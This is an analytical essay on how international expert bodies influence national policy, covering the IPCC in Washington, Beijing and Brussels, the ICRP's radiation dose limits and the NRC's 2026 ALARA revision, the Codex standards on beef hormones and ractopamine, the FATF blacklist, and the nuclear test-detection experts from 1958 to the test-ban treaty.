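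Delegates in Addis Ababa reduced the possible schedules to four. Bomzan (2026) lists them in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*. The fastest would finish the mitigation report in September 2028 and the slowest in July 2029. There is some justification for waiting. The panel chose the authors only in August 2025, and the technical part of the stocktake ends in June 2028, which leaves less than three years for work that usually takes longer. Poorer countries also have few officials who can review thousands of pages quickly. But a late report suits governments that would rather discuss targets without its findings, and Saudi Arabia and India have objected to much besides the dates. In March 2026 they demanded that an annex on climate tipping points be deleted from a routine progress report.

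The consensus rule gives each government a veto over dates and money as well as wording. Delegates left Addis Ababa without a budget for 2027, partly because some thought that certain budget proposals favoured a particular timetable. Without a budget, the secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it already has. Delegates agreed on a partial budget at an online meeting in early December. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on that meeting reports that the panel's chair, Jim Skea, called this budget a "severe compromise". More than 30 African governments had warned that poor electricity and internet connections would make it hard for them to attend, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to. Delegates postponed the decision on the timetable again, to a session in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments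 agreed on the dates before the end of 2026.

### Washington

The panel's 1995 assessment affected the American executive branch. In July 1996 Timothy Wirth, who led the American delegation at climate talks in Geneva, endorsed its findings and announced that the United States would support binding emission targets, which it had resisted until then.

A year later the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It advised the president not to sign any climate treaty that bound industrial countries without also setting commitments with deadlines for developing ones, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The senators did not dispute the panel's science, and they cited forecasts that developing countries' emissions could overtake those of industrial countries as early as 2015. President Clinton signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998, but it met neither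 of the Senate's conditions and he never submitted it for ratification.

George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol in March 2001. In May his staff asked the National Academy of Sciences which parts of climate science were uncertain and whether the panel's summaries differed in substance from its full reports. Within a month the academy replied that the panel's attribution of most recent warming to greenhouse gases "accurately reflects the current thinking of the scientific community". It noted that the summary emphasized uncertainty less than the chapters did, but that the lead authors had consented to the changes. Bush cited the academy's work in a speech that June and continued to oppose the protocol. He had rejected it two months before his staff asked for the review, so doubts about the panel are unlikely to have been his main reason.

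The panel's work entered American law through a regulatory finding. In 2009 the Environmental Protection Agency found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, which obliged it to regulate emissions from cars. It relied mainly on assessments by the panel, the US government's own climate research programme and the national academies. Industry groups and several states sued, arguing among other things that the agency had handed its judgement to outside bodies. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2012, holding that the agency had merely consulted the evidence, as it should. This is a clear case of adoption, although the agency could have reached the same finding from the American sources alone. In February 2026 the agency repealed the finding without having to refute the panel, mainly on the ground that the Clean Air Act had never given it the authority to regulate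 these emissions.

American policy towards the Paris Agreement has changed with each president. The United States joined under Barack Obama in 2016, left under Donald Trump in 2020, rejoined under Joe Biden in February 2021, and left again under Trump on 27 January 2026. Meanwhile, the panel reported the cause of warming with increasing certainty.

On 7 January 2026 Trump ordered departments to leave 66 international organisations. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists both the panel and the UN climate convention among them. The convention is a treaty, and the American exit takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the official UN notice, *United States of America* (2026). The panel, by contrast, has no procedure for leaving. Any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take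 part, so a government that wants to leave can only stop attending, nominating authors and paying.

The United States had already done all three, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the withdrawal explains. It missed the panel's session in Hangzhou in early 2025, its first absence since 1988, and paid nothing that year. NASA also ended the contract for the office that supported the mitigation group. The United States had supplied about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions in the panel's history, some 67 million dollars. American scientists are still taking part. Fifty-five of the next reports' authors work at American institutions, and universities and charities have raised money for their travel. As things stand, they will help to write the reports while their government has no say in the wording. A later president could reverse this by sending a delegation to the next session, whereas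 lawyers disagree about whether returning to the convention would need a new Senate vote.

### Beijing

China takes part in the panel's scientific work but is cautious in its diplomacy. A Chinese scientist has co-chaired the physical science group in every cycle since the late 1990s. The government also commissions its own national assessments. The first appeared in 2006, and others followed in 2011 and 2015. The assessments cover much of the same literature as the panel's reports, but they concentrate on Chinese rivers, harvests and coasts and on the cost of cutting emissions in China. Officials in Beijing can therefore get most of the panel's information from a domestic source.

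Chinese delegates have often tried to soften the text in approval sessions. At a session on impacts in Brussels in April 2007, China and Saudi Arabia objected to stating with "very high confidence" that warming was already affecting natural systems on every continent. The meeting kept the statement but dropped the confidence level. China's objections in Berlin in 2014 and its current support for a later timetable fit the same pattern of resisting wording or timing that might increase the pressure on fast-growing economies. Chinese scientists do not always follow their diplomats. At the March 2026 session Xiaoye Zhang, the Chinese co-chair of the physical science group, defended the annex on tipping points against Saudi Arabia and India, saying that the panel should include a subject when a "mountain of evidence" supports it.

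China's targets became much stronger over the same period. In 2009 it promised to cut emissions per unit of economic output by 40 to 45 per cent by 2020, which allowed total emissions to keep rising. In a 2014 agreement with Obama, Xi Jinping said Chinese emissions would peak around 2030. In September 2020 he pledged carbon neutrality before 2060, and in 2025 he promised to cut greenhouse gases by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035.

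The panel had some indirect influence on the 2060 target. The 2018 special report had estimated that carbon dioxide emissions must fall to net zero around 2050 to hold warming to 1.5°C, and around 2070 to hold it below 2°C. Before Xi's announcement, researchers led by Tsinghua University and the veteran climate negotiator Xie Zhenhua had modelled how China could contribute to both goals, so the global estimates probably reached the leadership through Chinese experts. The government also had other reasons to act. Smog had become a political problem in the cities, China imported most of its oil, and its companies already led the world in solar panels and batteries. The announcement also gave China a diplomatic advantage, because the United States was about to leave the Paris Agreement.

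### Brussels

The European Union has cited the panel more than either of the other two governments has, but the EU's best-known climate goal did not come from the panel. In June 1996 environment ministers declared that global temperatures should not rise more than 2°C above the pre-industrial level, and that carbon dioxide should therefore stay below 550 parts per million. They referred to the panel's 1995 assessment, which had recommended no limit. The two-degree figure had circulated among European advisers for several years. The two limits were also inconsistent under the panel's best estimate, which was that doubling carbon dioxide from about 280 parts per million would eventually warm the world by 2.5°C. At 550 parts per million, warming would reach about 2.4°C. The economist Richard Tol later reviewed the official case for the target and found its arguments weak.

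The Union's first long-term emission target is a better example of the panel's influence. In its 2007 assessment, the panel estimated that industrial countries would need to cut emissions by 80 to 95 per cent from 1990 levels by 2050 for the world to keep greenhouse gases at a low concentration. In October 2009 the European Council adopted the same range and attributed it to the panel. European leaders are unlikely to have chosen such a wide and unusual range independently. The figures came from a table in the full report, not from the summary that governments had approved line by line, so their usefulness did not depend on that approval.

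The European Climate Law of 2021 makes net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050 binding on the Union and requires a cut of at least 55 per cent by 2030, compared with 1990. Its preamble calls the panel's 2018 report a "strong scientific basis" for action. The European Commission proposed the 2050 goal in November 2018, seven weeks after the report appeared, and the date matches the panel's estimate for global net-zero carbon dioxide emissions. But heads of government had asked the Commission for a long-term strategy that March, before the report came out, and several member states already wanted net zero. The 55 per cent target came from negotiations within the EU, not from the panel.

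European governments also responded differently to the same report. When the European Council endorsed the 2050 goal in December 2019, Poland, which depended heavily on coal, declined to commit to it. Poland agreed to the Union's stronger 2030 target a year later, after long negotiations over money for the countries that had to change the most.

### Whether the reports changed policy or justified it

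The panel may have changed policy wherever domestic politics allowed it, or governments may have chosen their policies on other grounds and then cited the panel for support. The second interpretation explains much of the timing. European ministers picked 2°C without a recommendation from the panel, and Bush rejected Kyoto before he asked about the science. Even the 2018 report followed a political decision. Governments wrote the aim of 1.5°C into the Paris Agreement in 2015, largely at the insistence of small island states, and then invited the panel to study it.

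Governments' targets followed the panel's figures too closely for the reports to have been used only for show. The range of 80 to 95 per cent entered European policy unchanged, and many countries adopted the 2050 date within a few years of the 2018 report. Wirth's 1996 announcement also committed the United States to something it had previously opposed. Most likely, domestic politics decided whether a government would act, while the panel strongly influenced the numbers and dates that a willing government chose. Those numbers matter because a government that has promised net zero by 2050 must plan for a different energy system from one that has promised a cut of 80 per cent.

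The United States, China and the European Union received the same reports at the same time, so the reports alone cannot explain why their policies diverged. The United States is the strongest comparison, because its policy reversed three times between 2016 and 2026 while its constitution, economy and scientific institutions changed little. Changes of president explain those reversals far better than anything the panel published.

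The comparison cannot show what the three governments would have done without the panel. All three helped to shape the panel's summaries, the European Union mainly through its member states. They may also be the governments that needed the panel least, because each could commission an assessment from its own scientists, and the United States and China regularly did. The panel's reports may matter more to a small country with few climate scientists, but evidence from these three governments cannot show whether they do.

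## Technical standards that become national rules: radiation and food

Unlike the climate panel, which may not recommend policies, standing technical committees make specific recommendations, such as the maximum radiation dose a worker may receive in a year or the maximum amount of a drug that may remain in pork. Regulators can copy these figures directly into law.

No government has to adopt an international body's recommended limit, but doing so saves years of work and makes the limit easier to defend in court. In 2002 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a resident who wanted stricter limits on emissions from a nearby mobile phone mast. The government had based its limits on the guidelines of a private scientific body, the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection, and the judges held that it did not have to tighten them in response to unproven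 suspicions. Shared limits also make trade easier. A company whose product meets a shared limit can sell it wherever regulators use that limit, whereas a country with its own limit may require foreign suppliers to test their goods again.

### One dose limit in Europe, China and the United States

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) is a private charity whose members elect their own successors. Radiologists founded it in 1928 at a congress in Stockholm, when doctors and technicians were still falling ill from the X-rays and radium they worked with.

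The ICRP's limits have become much stricter. The daily dose it considered tolerable in 1934 would add up to roughly 500 millisieverts (mSv) in a working year. The millisievert is a unit of radiation dose that accounts for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. People receive an average of about 2.4 mSv a year from natural sources. By 1977 the ICRP's limit for workers was 50 mSv a year. In 1990 it recommended 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years, with no more than 50 in any single year. New studies of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors had shown that a given dose caused about three times as many fatal cancers as the ICRP had assumed in 1977.

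Other institutions then turned the recommendation into law. In 1996 the International Atomic Energy Agency and five other international organisations included the new limit in their joint safety standards. The European Union adopted it the same year in a directive that gave member states until May 2000 to change their laws. A second directive, in 2013, tightened the limit slightly, to 20 mSv in any single year, except in special circumstances. China had used the old limit of 50 mSv since the 1980s. In 2002 it issued a national standard based on the agency's text, with the same five-year average and the same ceiling of 50 mSv in a single year.

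The EU and China are unlikely to have arrived at such an unusual formula independently, so they clearly adopted it from the ICRP. But governments might have lowered the old limit even without the ICRP. Britain's radiation protection board had the same data from Japan, and in 1987 it advised employers to keep workers' average dose below 15 mSv a year. European countries would probably have lowered their limits anyway, but to several different figures.

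The United States kept the limit of 50 mSv for workers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors and most uses of radioactive material. It last overhauled its radiation rules in 1991, adopting most of the ICRP's 1977 recommendations along with its newer, lower limit for the general public, 1 mSv a year. In the same rule it rejected the new limit for workers, citing its experience as a regulator. The NRC later found that lowering the limit was not worth the cost because workers were already receiving less, as McDermott reported for the Associated Press in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule* (2026).

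In 2008 the NRC's staff recommended bringing its rules into line with the ICRP, and the commissioners told them to start the technical groundwork. But in 2012 the commissioners rejected the staff's proposal to prepare a lower limit for workers. Most people who commented on the remaining changes in 2014 opposed them, largely because they doubted the safety benefits justified the cost, and the NRC abandoned the project in 2016.

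The American refusal had little practical effect. A second rule, also derived from the ICRP's advice, required American employers to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), and average doses stayed well below 50 mSv. No court or trading partner penalised the United States for refusing.

### The linear no-threshold model

ALARA depends on the *linear no-threshold model*, which assumes that the extra risk of cancer is proportional to the dose, however small the dose. The UN's fallout committee used the same assumption in 1958 to estimate deaths from nuclear tests.

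The main evidence comes from the Japanese atomic bomb survivors, whose extra risk of solid cancers (all cancers except blood cancers such as leukaemia) rises in proportion to dose. The NRC quotes the ICRP's judgement that this pattern holds down to roughly 100 mSv. Below that level, cancers from other causes hide any effect, so the model extends the straight line from higher doses down to zero.

Small doses are hard to study because any extra cancer deaths are difficult to distinguish from chance variation. About 20 per cent of Americans die of solid cancers, which would be 2,000 people in a group of 10,000. The ICRP's rounded estimate is that 1,000 mSv adds 5 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer. If risk is proportional to dose, exposing each of the 10,000 people to 100 mSv would cause about 50 extra deaths, and 10 mSv each would cause five. But the number of cancer deaths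 in a group of this size typically varies by about 40 through chance alone. To detect the effect of 10 mSv with reasonable confidence, researchers would need about two and a half million people and would have to know exactly how many would have died without the radiation. Small differences in smoking or diet could still have a larger effect than the radiation.

The data at low doses are therefore also compatible with other models. Cells might repair all the damage below some threshold, or small doses might even be beneficial, an idea called hormesis. The ICRP warned in 1977 that the true risk at low doses might be smaller than the straight line implies, and it now assumes a gentler slope there. However, the NRC cites a 2020 review of low-dose studies, which concluded that any threshold could not be higher than about 10 mSv, a fifth of what an American worker may legally receive in a year.

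The model is also convenient for regulators. If harm is proportional to dose, they can add up a worker's exposures from different sources and years and treat the total as a measure of risk. If harm began only above a threshold, the effect of each new exposure would depend on how much the worker had already received and how quickly the body had recovered.

If every dose of radiation carries some risk, doses within the legal limit do too, and reducing them further is worthwhile as long as it is cheap enough. The ALARA principle ("as low as reasonably achievable") makes such reductions a legal duty. Its critics say that inspectors and employers came to ignore the word "reasonably".

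### The American order of May 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise all its regulations within 18 months. He aimed to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. The order stated that the linear no-threshold model and ALARA "lack sound scientific basis" (Zhang, *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards*, 2026). Trump told the NRC to reconsider its reliance on both and consider fixed limits instead.

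In 2025 researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, a government research centre, also argued for ending ALARA and raising the dose limits, as the American Nuclear Society reported in *INL makes a case for eliminating ALARA and setting higher dose limits*. The Energy Department removed ALARA from the rules for its own reactors without public consultation.

The NRC published its proposal on 15 July 2026. The agency kept the model, which it called "the most appropriate" basis for radiation protection, because it had found no alternative that scientists agreed on and regulators could use. It also rejected the idea of a fixed level below which workers would face no risk of cancer, because scientists do not agree that such a level exists. The proposal would keep the basic limits of 50 mSv a year for workers and 1 mSv for the public but allow higher doses in some cases.

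The NRC's main proposed change was to replace ALARA with a "graded approach", in which employers' duties increase with the dose. As under existing rules, employers would have to train workers who might receive more than 1 mSv a year and monitor the individual doses of those who might receive more than 5 mSv. They would no longer have a general duty to reduce doses below the limit of 50 mSv. They could also reject an extra precaution as too expensive. The NRC gave 5,200 dollars as an example of a reasonable price for sparing ten workers 1 mSv each.

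In *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era*, NRC chairman Ho Nieh denied that this would lower the standard of safety and argued that engineers can design better reactors when they know exactly what the regulator expects. The NRC estimated savings of only about $9.5 million a year for the whole industry, though it said it could not quantify every benefit. If ALARA has held back nuclear power as much as the order implies, most of the benefit must come from reactors not yet built.

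Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, told McDermott that the NRC should improve ALARA instead of abolishing it. Lyman also objected to a proposal to raise the standard for radioactive emissions from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year, calculated for a hypothetical person living at a plant's boundary. Kathryn Higley, who leads the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, a scientific body chartered by Congress, pointed out that ALARA had kept workers' doses far below 50 mSv. If ALARA is abolished, she said, the United States may need to align its limit with the international one, which also comes from the ICRP.

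The Conference of Radiation Control Program Directors (CRCPD), which represents state officials, told the NRC that all EU countries follow the ICRP's limit for workers and that leaving shared standards could complicate trade. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, instead asked for a formal scientific review, with a deadline, of whether the linear no-threshold model is still the best available.

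In March 2026 NRC officials said they would have the new rules ready by the president's deadline of 23 November, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). On 31 August a group of state attorneys general (2026) called the scale and speed of the changes "deeply concerning" and complained that the NRC had refused every request for more time to comment. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) shows that by 1 September the NRC had scheduled the final radiation rule for 17 February 2027, almost three months after the deadline.

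A hostile president thus persuaded the NRC to give up the ALARA principle, but not the model behind it. The NRC had no ready replacement for the model, and in 2021 it had rejected three petitions to drop it, saying that no authoritative advisory body supported hormesis as a basis for regulation. Opponents would have quoted that decision in court if the NRC had reversed itself five years later without new evidence. Even while abandoning ALARA, the NRC argued at length that its new approach would still satisfy the International Atomic Energy Agency's standards.

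### How a trade agreement changed the food standards

The Codex Alimentarius Commission sets international food standards. The UN's food and health agencies created it in 1963, and its members are 188 countries and the European Union. Unlike the members of the ICRP, its delegates represent governments.

For a drug given to farm animals, a separate committee of scientists looks for the highest dose that had no effect in experiments. It divides this dose by a safety factor, often 100 for animal studies, to estimate how much a person could eat every day for life without harm. The committee then proposes limits for the drug in each part of the animal, cautiously assuming that a person eats 300 grams of muscle, 100 grams of liver, 50 grams of kidney and 50 grams of fat a day. Government delegates decide whether to adopt these limits as Codex standards.

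For three decades governments could ignore the standards without consequence, and many did. This changed on 1 January 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) opened with an agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health among its founding treaties. Governments still do not have to follow Codex, but the agreement gives them strong reasons to:

- If a country's food rule conforms to a Codex standard, WTO judges presume that the rule is legal.
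- If the rule is stricter, the government must justify it with a scientific assessment of the risk.
- An exporting country that doubts the justification can bring a case.
- If the importing country loses and keeps its rule, the WTO can authorise the exporter to impose extra tariffs on its goods.

This is the clearest example of enforcement by an outside body. The presumption of legality is useful in other fields too. European law, for example, offers a similar presumption to companies that follow official technical standards for AI.

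### Beef hormones

Many American farmers give their cattle hormones to make them grow faster. European consumers turned against the practice around 1980, after Italian authorities found residues of a banned hormone in baby food made from veal. The European Community banned growth hormones in its own cattle and from 1989 refused to import beef from treated animals.

The United States wanted Codex to declare the hormones safe, but Codex members rejected the proposed standards in 1991. In July 1995, six months after the trade agreement took effect, they adopted standards for five hormones in a secret ballot, by 33 votes to 29 with seven abstentions. The United States and Canada then challenged the European ban at the WTO.

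In January 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against Europe, but on narrower grounds than a panel had the year before. The panel had held that a food rule must conform to an international standard unless the government can justify an exception. The appeal judges said this would give Codex's recommendations "obligatory force and effect", which governments had never agreed to. Europe could aim for more protection than Codex offered, even for zero risk. But it needed a risk assessment that supported the ban, and its studies covered the dangers of hormones in general, not the residues in meat from treated cattle.

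The close vote of 1995 may have made little difference to this result. The European ban also covered a sixth hormone, for which Codex had no standard, and Europe lost on that one too because it lacked a risk assessment. The main reason for the result was the trade agreement's requirement for evidence. The Codex standards made the ban look unscientific and helped the complainants before the panel, but the appeal judges would probably have reached the same conclusion without them.

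Europe kept the ban, so in 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to impose tariffs on 116.8 million dollars of European goods a year, and Canada on 11.3 million Canadian dollars. The United States put tariffs of 100 per cent on products such as Roquefort cheese, truffles and mustard. The European Union commissioned new studies and rewrote its law in 2003, but a second round of litigation ended in 2008 without settling whether the revised law was legal. Under a compromise in 2009, the Union allowed more imports of beef from untreated cattle, and the United States began to lift its tariffs.

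Europe's economy was large enough to absorb the retaliation and keep a popular ban. A poorer country that depended on one or two exports could not have held out so easily. WTO enforcement therefore puts much more pressure on some governments than on others, although all have the same legal obligation.

### Ractopamine

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The United States, Canada and Brazil allowed it and wanted a Codex standard, while the European Union and China prohibited it. The scientific committee had based its safe daily intake on a study of six healthy men. The highest dose that had no effect was 67 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. The committee divided this by 50 and rounded the result down to 1 microgram per kilogram, or 60 micrograms a day for a person weighing 60 kilograms.

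The proposed limits were 10 micrograms per kilogram of muscle or fat, 40 in liver and 90 in kidney. Someone who ate the committee's standard daily portions would take in 3 micrograms from muscle, 4 from liver, 4.5 from kidney and 0.5 from fat. The total of 12 micrograms is a fifth of the safe intake, although the animals also convert some of the drug into other substances, which add to the exposure.

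The European Food Safety Authority objected in 2009 that a study of six men was too small to establish a safe intake of ractopamine, especially as one had dropped out because his heart was pounding. European officials also opposed giving drugs to healthy animals merely to make them grow. China objected that many of its people eat pigs' lungs and other organs for which Codex proposed no limit. Chinese authorities had also dealt with a series of poisonings from clenbuterol, a stronger drug of the same family that farmers used illegally. As the world's largest pork producer, China also had an interest in keeping out cheaper American meat.

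After four years of deadlock, Codex adopted limits for ractopamine in July 2012 by 69 votes to 67, with seven abstentions. Neither the European Union nor China lifted its ban. The United States had taken the EU to the WTO over hormones, but it did not bring a case against either ban on ractopamine. Instead, large American meat companies gradually moved away from the drug. Smithfield stopped using it in much of its production in 2013, and Tyson and JBS's American business followed in 2019, when China urgently needed imported pork. In a January 2020 trade deal with the United States, China's only promise about ractopamine was to assess its risks.

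Taiwan, which has no seat at Codex, responded differently. Its parliament allowed beef with ractopamine residues less than three weeks after the vote, and its health ministry set the limit for muscle at the Codex figure of 10 micrograms per kilogram. The government had been under American pressure over beef for years and wanted to satisfy Washington, and the new standard gave it a respectable reason to do so. The size of the market seems to explain these responses better than the science does, since exporters changed their methods to sell to China and Taiwan changed its law to improve relations with the United States.

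### The Financial Action Task Force

A blacklist can put more pressure on governments than a trade court. The Group of Seven large, rich democracies founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. Its forty recommendations include requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. They are not legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them.

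The task force is a borderline case of an advisory body, since its assessors visit countries and publish the failings they find. It puts governments with serious gaps on a "grey list" and those it considers most dangerous on a blacklist. In 2022 it added Myanmar to the blacklist, which already contained Iran and North Korea. It asks its members to apply countermeasures against the worst offenders, but much of the pressure comes from private banks. They examine payments to listed countries more closely, charge more for them or stop handling them. Development lenders can create similar pressure by attaching standards to their loans.

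Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund that a country's capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6 per cent of national output when the task force adds it to the grey list. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries criminalized the financing of terrorism sooner than comparable unlisted countries. Pakistan, which the task force listed in 2018, passed more than a dozen laws to satisfy it and left the list in 2022. These laws are good evidence of influence because they followed a published list of demands, but they do not prove that enforcement improved as much.

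The European Union could accept losing exports of cheese and mustard to keep its hormone ban. A listed country has a harder choice, because being listed can cause delays and higher costs for nearly every company that receives money from abroad.

### Votes become political

Governments have more reason to fight over a standard's content once other institutions enforce it. Before 1995, a government that opposed a Codex standard could let it pass and ignore it at home, but after 1995 letting it pass might give a trading partner an argument for a future lawsuit. In a 2005 study, Frode Veggeland and Svein Ole Borgen found that the trade agreement had made Codex meetings more adversarial and had led governments to pay more attention to their trade interests there.

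The hormone votes fit this account but do not prove it. Members had already split over hormones in 1991, before the agreement existed, though negotiators were by then discussing a role for Codex in it. Codex still adopts most of its standards by consensus. Members split openly mostly over a few products, such as hormones and ractopamine, on which large exporters and importers have opposite interests. They had to vote again in 2023 over zilpaterol, another drug that makes cattle leaner.

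A narrow vote also weakens the standard itself, because regulators copy international limits partly in the belief that they represent scientific agreement. This limit passed by 69 votes to 67. In trade law it has the same status as one that every member supported, but the European Union and China could keep their bans and point to the large minority that shared their doubts.

The task force decides by consensus, but its lists have become political too. In 2021 India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, told members of his party that Pakistan had stayed on the grey list because of India's efforts. Assessors had documented real gaps in Pakistan's laws, but his remark let Pakistani officials dismiss the listing as the work of a rival.

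The ICRP has avoided such contests. Governments do not vote in it, and no country faces a trade court or blacklist for ignoring its dose limits. When American politicians objected to its model of radiation risk, they pressured their own regulator rather than the ICRP.

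## Expert groups appointed by rival governments: nuclear tests and cyber conduct

When rival governments want to settle a technical question, they often send specialists whom they can instruct, unlike the members of the ICRP. By the time these experts sign a text, their governments have usually consented to it. But the agreement lasts only as long as both governments want it to, as American and Soviet scientists discovered within months of their first attempt.

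### The Geneva Conference of Experts, 1958

The United States wanted a working detection system before any ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. In April 1958 President Eisenhower proposed that experts from both sides meet to work out how to detect secret tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a ban was a political matter but agreed a month later. Richards and Zavales (1996) explain in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that Moscow saw the meeting as a formality before an inevitable treaty, while Washington saw it as a way to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

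The conference met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. Secretary of State Dulles had told reporters that the American scientists would need no political guidance. But Barth points out in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the choice of delegates was itself political, since it balanced an opponent of a test ban against a moderate supporter, under a neutral chairman. The Soviet team included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

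Herbert Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for the CIA, describes how instructions from Moscow affected the talks. The Soviet experts first demanded a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. When the West refused, they asked for a day's delay, "obviously to obtain instructions", and then gave way. For several weeks they resisted using aircraft to collect radioactive debris, because their government feared aerial spying, but they finally accepted flights by the host country's planes with foreign observers on board. On less sensitive subjects, evidence could change their position quickly. After three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 measurements of sound waves from real tests, the Soviet delegation accepted that instruments could detect the sound of explosions only at much shorter distances than it had proposed.

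Underground tests were the hardest to detect. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every distant seismograph should be upwards, whereas in an earthquake the ground should move downwards first in at least some places. The experts agreed that five stations had to record this first movement clearly.

Western scientists calculated that the world would need about 650 stations to distinguish earthquakes from explosions of one kiloton, equal to 1,000 tons of TNT. The Soviet delegation proposed about 100. The experts settled for a less sensitive system, which would identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and about ten ships for this system. The Soviet experts had wanted 130 posts but accepted his figure just before the conference ended.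 The Soviet Union would have had to admit 15 to 20 posts, each with a staff of at least 30.

Even this network would have left between 20 and 100 suspicious events a year unexplained, and the experts agreed that inspectors should be able to visit the sites. They did not settle who would send the inspectors. The West wanted every unexplained event to lead to an inspection, whereas the Soviet Union wanted a veto.

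The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower invited the Soviet Union to negotiate a treaty. The talks opened on 31 October, and the first Soviet draft relied on the experts' network to check that states complied. Both governments had thus accepted the experts' plan as a starting point, although the Americans already had doubts about it.

### How new data undid the agreement

The experts in Geneva had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, an American test of 1.7 kilotons called Rainier. In October 1958 the United States carried out several more in Nevada. On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator told Tsarapkin that the results made detection look much harder. The Geneva network would be reliable only above about 20 kilotons, four times the agreed threshold.

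The RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military, then produced a theory of *decoupling*, which held that exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity might make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. An American review panel thought a tenfold reduction was more likely, but even that would have let a state hide a substantial test.

Soviet diplomats refused for most of 1959 to discuss the new data. When the experts finally met again in November, they could not agree even on how strong a signal a given explosion produced. The American scientists described the measurements with the formula

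M = 3.65 + log Y,

where M is the seismic magnitude, Y is the size of the explosion in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10. The Soviet scientists excluded some readings as unreliable and arrived at

M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y.

The two formulas give similar magnitudes for a 20-kiloton explosion, 4.95 and 5.07, but for a one-kiloton explosion they give 3.65 and 4.2. Small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, so this gap greatly changed the estimated number of natural events that inspectors might mistake for a bomb. The Americans expected 25,000 earthquakes a year at least as strong as a one-kiloton explosion, and the Soviet experts expected 3,000. The 1958 conference had estimated 10,000.

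Barth found that each scientist's position matched his nationality exactly. He saw no evidence that either government had told its experts to distort the data. The American instructions listed questions to discuss and did not tell the scientists to disagree. Hans Bethe, a physicist who strongly supported a test ban, defended the decoupling theory alongside one of its inventors, Albert Latter, who opposed a ban. The measurements were sparse enough to support either interpretation, and the experts on both sides chose the one that suited their government.

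By 1981 seismologists put a one-kiloton explosion in Nevada at magnitude 3.92, about halfway between the values given by the two formulas. The Americans had been far too pessimistic on the larger question of whether a ban could be policed. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s researchers knew that the true number was close to zero. Richards and Zavales conclude that the Geneva network, which was never built, would have worked much better than its designers promised.

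The mistaken belief that nobody could police underground tests helped to prevent a complete ban in 1963, when the three powers settled for a partial one. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 tests underground. Better seismology might not have secured a complete ban, however, because the two sides never agreed on inspections. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and Khrushchev would allow no more than three.

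### The Group of Scientific Experts

Seismologists from both blocs continued to meet occasionally at the disarmament talks in Geneva. After one such meeting in July 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that only a continuous effort would produce results. Sweden proposed a standing group, and on 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference created the Group of Scientific Experts. *The GSE Story* (Console 2025), a lecture by a former member, lists participants from both military alliances and from neutral countries such as Sweden and India. A Chinese expert was attending by 1986.

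Governments asked the group to design a worldwide system for exchanging seismic data, not to decide whether tests should be banned, so the experts could keep working while their governments disagreed about a ban. In their design, each station would routinely report a short summary of every signal, including its arrival time and strength, and would send the full recording only when another country asked for it.

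The group tested its design in three large trials, using mainly natural earthquakes:

- In 1984 stations sent their summaries over the telecommunications network that weather services use.
- In 1991 they also sent full recordings by faster links, and data centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results. The Soviet Union had proposed exchanging such recordings in 1986.
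- From January 1995 to February 2000 a single prototype centre in Arlington collected the data. More than 50 countries took part, and the centre catalogued 99,212 events.

In 1959 the experts argued over a few explosions that one side had set off and measured. By the 1990s the group had a large set of measurements that its members had collected jointly, using methods they had all agreed on beforehand.

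Governments negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty between 1994 and 1996. According to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, the negotiators "drew heavily" on the group's results. Ringdal and Mykkeltveit belonged to the group, but the treaty supports the claim. Its seismic network has 50 primary stations that send data continuously and 120 auxiliary stations that send recordings on request, an arrangement the group was already testing. The prototype centre's software later went to the treaty's data centre in Vienna. The full system, which adds sensors for sound in the air and oceans and for radioactive particles, has 337 facilities.

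This is as clear a case of adoption as the ICRP's dose limit, but the group did not bring about the ban. It met for almost eighteen years before governments began to negotiate, which they did only after the Cold War had ended and Russia and the United States had stopped testing. The group's preparation helps explain how negotiators then finished in less than three years.

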